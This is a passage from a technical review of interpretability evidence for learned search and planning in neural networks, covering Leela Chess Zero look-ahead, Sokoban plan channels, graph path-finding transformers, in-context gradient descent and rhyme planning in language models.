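Winning games is poor evidence of search. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes constructed networks for Connect Four and Othello that contain only heuristics. The Connect Four network won over 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the Othello network won about 87%. The two networks lost all 1,600 of their games against a program that searches. The paper treats search as the only difference between the two opponents, but the searching program also evaluates positions, so the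 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Still, these networks would make good controls for interpretability methods because they don't search.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the search program uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network alone was still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, even though it chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers.

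The researchers looked for signs that the network uses later moves to choose the current one. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. A network that looks ahead should use information about the rook's move when choosing the knight's. Leela is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for h4 played a special role.

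From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They then made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They made interchange interventions (which many researchers call activation patching) on one square and one layer at a time, with the altered position as the source and the original as the base. They measured how much each intervention reduced the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

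In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. There are usually 61 other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square. Patching the most influential of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also traced how some of this information moves between squares. A transformer moves it through attention heads, each of which has a table of 4,096 entries that determine how much information each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the entry for that pair of squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller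 effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A rook head, for example, mostly connects squares along rows and columns. In puzzles where a rook made the third move and the line continued, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook moved to. They did the same for knights and bishops. This should hide the consequences of the third move, and it reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

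A probe trained to predict the third move's destination from Leela's activations and the first move's destination peaked at 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Together, these experiments show that Leela uses information about a later move, and the controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the interventions mostly made the correct move less likely. The researchers did not specify an algorithm that predicts which move Leela would choose after each intervention, so we can't calculate an interchange-intervention accuracy.

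The square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, which is surprising because minimax evaluates a move by considering the replies to it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Is one line of play a search?

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single best line and did not test whether Leela compares that line with others. In a post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner calls comparing lines an important ingredient of search. Leela might instead examine one promising line and, if that line fails, choose a move that merely looks safe.

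In the two-move game, looking ahead along one line can work well. A player could compute B1, the left move's worst-case value, then go left if it is 1 and right if it is 0. This player never looks at the endings on the right, but always chooses a move with the highest worst-case value, because the right move is at least as good whenever the left is worth 0. The player differs from minimax only in the nine positions where both moves are worth 0. Looking ahead along one line is only one part of a search, and good play doesn't show that the other parts exist.

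A commenter on the post doubts that the experiments show even look-ahead. The network could have learned a pattern, such as "move the knight to g6 if the king is on h8, a rook can reach h4 and no bishop can block". Using this pattern would also require information about h4, so patching that square would impair the network's play either way. Jenner replies that memorised patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum, depending on how many different positions share a mechanism. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and considers the attention heads the best evidence that it has shared mechanisms.

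The commenter suggests training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leaving one type of checkmate out of the training data for the predictions. A network that follows its own moves to the end of the line should still recognise that type, while one that relies on patterns should not. Jenner expects the network to generalise to a narrow missing type anyway if the two outputs share most of the network, so the result could be hard to interpret.

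*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence for shared mechanisms. The attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the move before it, typically because the opponent captures the piece. The head seems to respond to this pattern whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. But Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head matters more in lines that don't, so Leela's look-ahead seems to include both reusable and specialised parts. Probes could also detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy.

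Cruz also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether Leela compares lines. He collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of one line's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Patching the square of its third move often had the same effect, as we would expect if Leela evaluates each first move partly by what follows it.

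However, Leela's probabilities have to add up to 1. If two moves each have a score of 2 and we lower one score to 0, the standard formula for converting scores to probabilities raises the other move from 50% to 88%, although its own score hasn't changed. The comparison might therefore happen only at the output, where the network's design supplies the list of legal moves and the rule that turns their scores into probabilities. This would still be a simple form of search if each score depended on the consequences of the move. Raising the score of a firmly rejected move would be a stronger test than Cruz's patches, which weaken a line instead. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

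In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation for several moves at once in a more recent Leela network. They approximated the network's layers with features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. For each candidate move, they switched off one feature at a time and recorded the effect on the move's probability and on later features. They call the resulting network of influences a reasoning pathway.

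In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and ahead of another queen move at 26.1%. The pathway for the checkmate included the support of White's bishop and the defensive reach of Black's rook. The researchers traced Leela's failure to rank the checkmate first to features that gave too much weight to defence.

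They report that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This is consistent with a search that evaluates several moves at once, but Leela's design also encourages parallel pathways, because the final stage computes each move's score from only the squares where the move starts and ends. A set of separate heuristics could also produce them. In this position, a reliable search only one move deep would have found the checkmate.

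Evidence that a network uses more of its layers is even less specific to search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares its finding to the way human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a network could also use extra layers to apply more heuristics or more detailed patterns.

### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

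Sandmann and colleagues' study of overridden chess puzzles shows that the result of Leela's look-ahead often doesn't determine its move, although it should if the look-ahead is part of a search. They applied Leela's final move-selecting stage to its earlier layers to find the move each layer would choose. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if a middle layer solved it but the final output was wrong.

They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last feed-forward part, which processes each square separately.

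Leela usually replaced the solution with a quiet move, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The researchers therefore suspected that late layers favour safe play. They tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations. The most effective direction, applied near the end of the network, made Leela's play less sensitive to the opponent's threats. With it, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

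In a separate collection of ordinary puzzles, the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement must therefore come from making bold moves more likely in puzzles where such moves are correct, rather than from uncovering solutions that look-ahead had already found. Steering is good evidence that caution blocks correct moves, but weaker evidence that look-ahead found those moves.

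A narrower experiment tested whether these solutions came from look-ahead. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first in the second-to-last layer. When they set the single entry in L12H12 to zero, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for some of the solutions, but in the other puzzles Leela could reach the same move without that connection.

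Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after Leela's choice, the estimate was higher for the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would nearly always have chosen the correct one. We could still describe Leela's final choice as the result of a search that favors safe positions, but in these puzzles the choice usually doesn't follow Leela's own estimates of the chance of winning.

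The training objective doesn't explain the failure either. Leela's network learns to imitate the full engine's choices, and on these puzzles the engine's search would have given the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a preference for safety, which works well in ordinary games, carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. A claim that Leela searches should therefore include how often look-ahead determines the move.

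### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The most studied network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so it can build up a plan over several rounds of computation. Its three layers each run three times before every move and carry information over to the next move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

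In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the player will next enter it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the activations for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so they weren't just computing the answers from the position.

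The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait. This readable plan appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given time to wait.

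To test whether the agent follows the plan, they designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They used the directions the probes had learned to mark the short route as unused and to add the first step of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these directions with random ones.

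| Layer changed | Player's route: learned direction | Player's route: random direction | Box's route: learned direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random directions worked surprisingly often, so just disturbing the network can change the route in some levels. The learned directions did much better, and they produced a specific alternative route that also solved the puzzle. Most of the chess experiments, by contrast, only made the correct move less likely.

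The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent first seems to plan an impossible route and then replaces it, or assigns boxes to different targets. These examples suggest that it rejects bad plans, but they don't show what makes one plan better than another. The interventions don't either, because they write part of a plan into the network instead of changing the plan's score.

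### Reading the algorithm from the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* fills much of this gap for a network of the same type. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many store future moves directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers call 59 of the channels "path channels" because these store the routes of boxes, the player or both.

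When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, for instance if one box will cross it soon and another will cross it later in a different direction.

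The rules for changing these plans are in the network's kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square, so that each new value depends on nearby old ones. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path usually goes straight for as long as it can.
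3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, which weakens it and gives an alternative a chance to grow.
4. If paths in different directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the others. The strongest one survives.

The third step works as a form of backtracking. In one level, a path growing back from the target went up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to an earlier junction, and the path took the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In similar tests on cases from 512 levels, removing the negative value stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

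To examine the fourth step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target. Both routes were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active.

This network therefore has identifiable candidates, a process that strengthens or weakens them, and a rule for choosing between them. It has no clear equivalent of the rule that a program such as A* uses to choose which path to explore next, because it extends many paths at once. Its preference for going straight is the closest equivalent.

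The evaluation is also unusual because the path channels do not record a route's length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step in training and so should prefer short routes. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. These results match the researchers' account, and the test is close to raising the score of a rejected option.

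The paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer and describes the path activations as similar to a learned value function. The evidence for search is strong, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective, which internal optimisation requires. The same activations store a path and determine how well it competes with other paths. The experiments show that we can change which path wins, but they don't show that the network contains a goal we could replace without changing the rest of the search.

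### Longer plans on larger boards

The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the surrounding walls, so larger boards test how general the procedure is. Its final stage accepts only the original size, so the researchers replaced that stage with a small model that predicts the network's next action from the last layer with 77.9% accuracy. Failures on larger boards could therefore come partly from the replacement.

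The network solved a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15 but not on larger ones. It solved the level with the misleading corridor at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. It failed on the larger boards because activations in the path channels became weaker as a path grew, and they faded before the two ends could meet.

The researchers therefore multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, without further training. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and the corridor level up to 40 × 40. A larger increase was less reliable. According to the main text, the network solved the 40 × 40 level with a factor of 1.4, but according to the appendix, it did so with 1.2 and got stuck in a loop at 1.4, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

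The account of plan extension explained a failure on new inputs and suggested a repair that worked, which is good evidence for it. The failure also limits the claim, because although the network applies the same rules on every board, how far it can plan depends on weights it learned for short distances.

### Why weights leave less freedom than a trained map

A flexible alignment map could supply the comparison between B1 and B2 that the lookup network lacks. An account based on weights avoids this problem because it has to identify the parts of the network that carry out each step, including the weights that compare B1 with B2. In the Sokoban network, the variables are existing channels and training has fixed the connections between them, so we can't adjust a map until the interventions succeed.

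Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than using probes. When the researchers tried to make the agent take a different action, they succeeded in 86.3% of cases by changing the box channels and in 82.5% by using a probe that reads the boxes' future moves. For the player's moves, the success rates were 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with a probe. The researchers believe the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

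The interpretation still depends partly on the researchers' choices. They labelled the channels by hand, corrected for channels that were shifted by up to two squares, and averaged many kernels to show the general pattern. The labels also fit imperfectly. A simple model based on the board and the future moves had a correlation of 66.4% with the activations of the box channels, and 21 channels have no clear interpretation. To check that their findings weren't specific to one network, the researchers labelled the channels of four others automatically. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

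The method may be difficult to extend to Leela. The Sokoban network stores information about each square in a matching position and often represents a direction in its own channel, whereas the chess researchers had to use probes and approximate features to interpret many of Leela's activations. Even the account of the smaller network is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box, moves on to another and then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers can't yet explain what determines when it switches. A slight change to an obstacle's shape can also make the agent choose a worse plan for no apparent reason.

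## What is the evidence of search in transformers trained on graphs and text?

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or numbers, and keeps a list of activations for each one. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own.

### Finding a path through a graph

Path-finding is a convenient test of search because the input contains both the options and the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a graph, written as a list of one-way connections between numbered points, along with a start and a goal. The network had to output the next point on a path to the goal. Proofs in a simple logic have the same structure, since a rule such as "if Alice has fur, then Alice sheds" connects one statement to another.

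The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must search along the branches to tell which one leads to the goal. Random graphs seldom need a lookahead above 2, and a network trained on them scored 93% at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at 5. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 points, then scored at least 96% on new graphs at every lookahead up to 20. A stored list of answers couldn't achieve this, because it would contain hardly any of the test graphs.

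Saparov and colleagues propose that the network uses an algorithm they call exponential path-merging. Suppose the start leads to two points, A and V. From A, a path runs through B, C and D to the goal, E. From V, another path runs through W, X and Y to a dead end, Z. The activations for each point store the set of points that it can reach:

| Stage | Set stored for A | Set stored for V |
|---|---|---|
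| After reading the connections | A, B | V, W |
| After one merge | A, B, C | V, W, X |
| After two merges | A, B, C, D, E | V, W, X, Y, Z |

In each merge, a point adds the set of the furthest point it can already reach. In the first merge, A adds B's set, which contains B and C, while C adds D's set and so has C, D and E. A then gets all of these in the second merge. The distance covered can double with every layer. Once E is in A's set and not in V's, the network should go to A. The same method works backwards if each point stores the points that lead to it.

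To find out whether trained networks do this, the researchers traced how information reached the answer, one example at a time:

1. Set each attention weight in the last layer to zero or to a large value, and keep the weights for which this lowers the score of the network's answer.
2. In earlier layers, keep the weights that affect either the answer or the weights from step 1.
3. Change individual points and positions in the input to see which of them each remaining weight depends on.
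4. Follow the information forward from the input, and discard every connection that the earlier steps can't explain or that doesn't lead to the answer.

An example counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every point on the correct path to the final answer. The method explained 92% to 99% of the examples at each difficulty for the network trained on balanced graphs, but never more than 5% for an untrained network. It therefore passes a control that flexible alignment maps failed.

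A network can form such a chain and still choose incorrectly. At a lookahead of 5, the researchers found the chain in 88% of examples in the network trained on random graphs, but the network answered only 26% of examples correctly. The trace shows that information about the path reaches the answer, but not that the network compares it with the goal correctly. A more direct test would be to write E into V's set and check whether the network goes to V. The method also ignores attention that doesn't fit the algorithm, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside it.

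### Is path-merging a search?

Path-merging has the parts that anyone claiming a network searches should identify. The candidates are the points next to the start. The network evaluates each candidate by checking whether the goal is in its set, then selects one that passes.

But the network doesn't choose which sets to merge. It expands every point's set at once, including those of points unrelated to the route, and the forward version does the same work whatever the goal is. This is closer to dynamic programming than to a search that follows one route at a time, because many points reuse the set stored for C. If we erased E from C's set after the first merge, every point that merges with C should lose it too.

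The sets also record only whether a point can reach the goal, not how long the route is. When there were several possible paths during training, the researchers picked the "correct" one at random. The network therefore searches for a route in a reasonable sense, but there is little reason to call this internal optimisation, since the target comes from the prompt.

### Why larger graphs were a problem

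Saparov and colleagues then fixed the network at eight layers and increased the graphs to as many as 50 points, with 14 training runs at each size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. Eight layers of path-merging could in theory cover more than a hundred steps, so the networks were deep enough, but they didn't learn the algorithm in training. The researchers also compared networks of 0.9 million to 60 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 points, and the larger networks didn't consistently need less data.

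The researchers conclude that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as the transformers tested and are trained differently. The experiments do show that a network can have enough layers to perform a search without learning to do it.

Even successful networks learned a less efficient version of the algorithm than the one in the table. Depending on the difficulty, 69% to 86% of the balanced network's merges used the largest sets available. The network had more layers than it needed, so training put little pressure on it to be more efficient. This also explains why a network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 scored 96% at 14 but 67% at 16 and about 50% at 20.

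Path-merging is also a search that the comparison by Eberle and colleagues would miss. They matched each layer of Llama-3.1 with a single step, but a network that merges sets for every room at once could solve the task perfectly without its layers matching those steps. In their experiment, the model had to say whether a given path was valid. The final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and to rooms on the incorrect path in three. They suggest that attention spreads step by step towards the goal instead of covering the whole graph. But a room can receive attention without affecting the answer, so this remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the attention.

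### Search written out in text

A language model can also search by writing down the options it has tried and reading them back. Saparov and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the network received a graph and the record of a depth-first search so far, and had to predict the next point to visit. In the second, it first selected a visited point with an unvisited neighbour and then named that neighbour. Networks with three or four layers could learn these tasks, because each prediction covers only one step. The networks still had more difficulty with larger graphs, and increasing their size didn't solve the problem.

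When a model writes out its search, the text contains the candidates and the record of dead ends, so we can find them without an alignment map. The search happens over the whole process of writing and rereading, and the network may do nothing like a search when it produces a single token. Eberle and colleagues point out that researchers have trained models to explore and backtrack in their written output, but that such text may have little to do with how a model reaches its answer. We can test whether the model relies on the text by changing it. If a model rejects an option because its notes call it a dead end, deleting that note should affect what it does next.

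### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the network runs gradient descent on the examples, which would make in-context learning a form of internal optimisation.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one attention layer could do this. The prompt contains N pairs of an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and the aim is to find a matrix W such that Wxᵢ is close to yᵢ. The error to minimise is

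L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). An attention layer can compute the same sum without softmax, the function that normally turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer takes the dot product of x with each earlier input xᵢ, multiplies the answer yᵢ by it, and adds up the results.

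For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.2. The layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. This is equivalent to gradient descent moving W from 0 to 1, halfway to the correct value of 2.

The researchers then trained a layer of this kind on random tasks, each with ten examples. Its error matched that of one step of gradient descent, and its predictions were almost identical, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. The error also stayed the same when they blended the trained weights with the ones they had worked out by hand, which is much better evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than matching answers alone.

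It is less clear that we should call the result optimisation. One step of gradient descent from zero is the same arithmetic as averaging the known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, so we can describe the layer either way. The paper discusses this connection. Neither W nor the error L appears in the layer's activations.

The two descriptions differ once there is a second layer. A second step of gradient descent uses the errors that remain after the first, which are 1 and 2 in the example, and improves the prediction from 3 to 4.5. In the hand-built version, the first layer replaces each answer with its remaining error. A researcher could swap one of these errors for another value and test whether the prediction changes as it would under gradient descent. However, deeper trained networks did better than plain gradient descent, which the researchers attribute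 to an extra step that transforms the inputs.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a follow-up closer to how language models learn, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. They proposed that the network fits a small model to the transitions it has seen so far and uses that model to predict the next item. Their hand-built version needs each token to contain two successive items. In trained networks with ordinary softmax attention, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and several earlier items when the task required a longer memory. These results confirm a prediction of the theory, but any method that learns from successive items would need to bring them together.

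Both papers use the term mesa-optimization, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. In the hand-built layers, the weights perform a step that reduces squared error, but no part of the network stores "squared error" as a target. New examples in the prompt change the solution, but using a different measure of error would require different weights. So even if the account is right, we can't find an objective in the network and replace it separately.

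### Other accounts of in-context learning

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) questions how far these results extend, arguing that the link to gradient descent relies on attention without softmax, regression tasks and a special token format. Later theory removes some of these restrictions. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves that transformers can run gradient descent on cross-entropy, the error measure normally used to train language models. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

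*When Context Sticks* (2026) also lists several rival explanations, including that a transformer chooses between standard statistical methods depending on the prompt, that it performs Bayesian inference, and that it relies on induction heads, which help match and retrieve patterns from the context. Some of these are compatible. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), transformers trained on a sequence task matched the predictions and attention patterns of a hand-built network that runs one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. The paper also proves that this step approximates the best possible Bayesian prediction. A network may therefore use mirror descent to approximate Bayesian inference.

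Other descriptions fit too many networks to be informative. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) claims that, "for any weights", transformers of a certain type perform belief propagation, a method of computing probabilities by passing messages between variables. If so, an untrained transformer of that type does it too, so the description can't explain what a trained one has learned.

The best way to tell the candidate algorithms apart is to compare them on inputs where they should fail differently. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which researchers designed inputs to mislead a transformer on linear regression. These inputs often failed to mislead classical learning algorithms, or even transformers trained from a different random start. If they were all running the same algorithm, the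 inputs should have misled them too. By 2026, researchers had good evidence that small networks use gradient-based methods on particular tasks, but the method varied with the task. These results don't establish that a large language model uses such methods when it learns from a prompt.

### Planned rhymes in Claude

Rhyming poetry can show whether a language model prepares for a word before writing it. In the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model began the second line of a couplet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found these features on the line-break token, and changes to them had an effect only when made at that token. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "like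 a starving rabbit".

The researchers then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a line that suited the word. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it described a meadow's "verdant green".

This is good evidence that the model writes towards a word it has already represented. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so a model that was still comparing possible endings by how well they rhyme should have rejected it, unless the intervention was strong enough to override the comparison. Like the experiments that wrote part of a route into the Sokoban agent, this one inserts a plan instead of changing a plan's score, so it doesn't show that the model has an evaluator.

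The evidence is also selective. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When a replacement model works differently

These features come from a transcoder, a second network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to reproduce the output of Claude's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers traced the connections in this replacement model and then tested them by intervening on Claude itself.

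*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a replacement for a network can give the right outputs using a different method from the original. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two parts. When Olah made about 5% of the training data the same list, three 1s followed by 0s, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer, even though the original network had memorised nothing.

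The transcoder is trained to use few features, which favours one memorised feature over three separate ones. Changing the input slightly shows how the memorised feature differs from the original. Suppose the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and sends the result to the first three outputs. For the list 1, 1, 1, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If we lower the first number to 0.5, the original gives 0.5, 1, 1, while this feature on its own gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

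The same thing could happen with the two-move game. In position 1111, the search-shaped network activates two units and compares them. A replacement trained to use fewer features could store that position as a special case. A researcher who examined only the replacement would then see part of a lookup table. In a language model, the replacement might show a direct link from a rhyme to a planned word where the original does something more complicated.

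Olah suggests training the replacement to respond to small changes in the input the way the original does. This nearly removed the memorised feature in the toy example, although he presents the work as preliminary and doubts that the responses should match perfectly in real models. The usual method also offers some protection, because a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, not just the last.

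In the study of Claude's poems, it is hard to deny that the features for "rabbit" affect the line, because the researchers changed the original model and observed its output. The problem casts more doubt on the proposed route from rhyming sounds to candidate words. Some of the interventions can't test this route, because the researchers held early layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain effects agree with the replacement model. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the original model writes.

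### Do other language models plan?

Nainani and colleagues used two tests for planning. First, a feature must favour a later token when researchers apply the model's word-scoring stage directly to it. Second, suppressing the feature early must remove that later token from the text and change both the next token and at least one token after it. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", but no feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the word appeared, so the model seems to have improvised.

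They also examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, but couldn't classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature promoting the "2" was active before the model had written the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed it, the model switched to a different method and failed. The feature might represent the whole formula rather than just the digit, but either way it affects much later text.

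An earlier version of Gemma, without instruction training, showed a hint of competing plans in the same task. It had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit", it is still unclear what ranks the two plans.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how common planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and call planning universal. To change the planned rhyme without using a replacement model, they added the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds, usually at the last word of the first line. They then tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme. For this test, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word and asked the model to fill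 in the ending. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen also steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, which the larger models produced about 40% of the time. They then made a stricter comparison by removing the final word from two lines, one written under steering and one written before it, and having the steered model complete each. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both, so the words written under steering did not lead up to it any better than the original words. They conclude that the models choose a rhyme in advance but do little to build the line around it.

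Both results can be true, because a slight influence on the wording is enough to beat chance but may be too small to show up in the second comparison. Maar and colleagues also remove only one word, so a model that starts preparing two words before the end would pass their test. Hanna and Ameisen found features of this kind in the larger models. For example, a feature for "night" became active just before the phrase "in the night". Steering unrelated stories with it sometimes produced the whole phrase.

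Where researchers intervene also matters. Intervening at the last word of the first line may only change the model's representation of how that word sounds, much as editing the prompt would. A plan stored at the line break is better evidence, and the studies agree more closely there. Maar and colleagues could steer effectively at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui replaced the line break's activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in 63% of attempts at the best layer, although they used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. The same intervention had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

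Planning also became stronger with model size in two studies of simpler tasks. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards a noun that needed "a" instead of "an", all 23 models changed the article to match. But Hanna and Ameisen found that only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model reliably wrote "an" where a planned word required it. The 4-billion and 8-billion models also had features for the planned word, but too few of these were active when the models made mistakes. The largest model in any of this 2026 work has 70 billion parameters, so weak planning in these models is poor evidence about the much stronger systems now in use.
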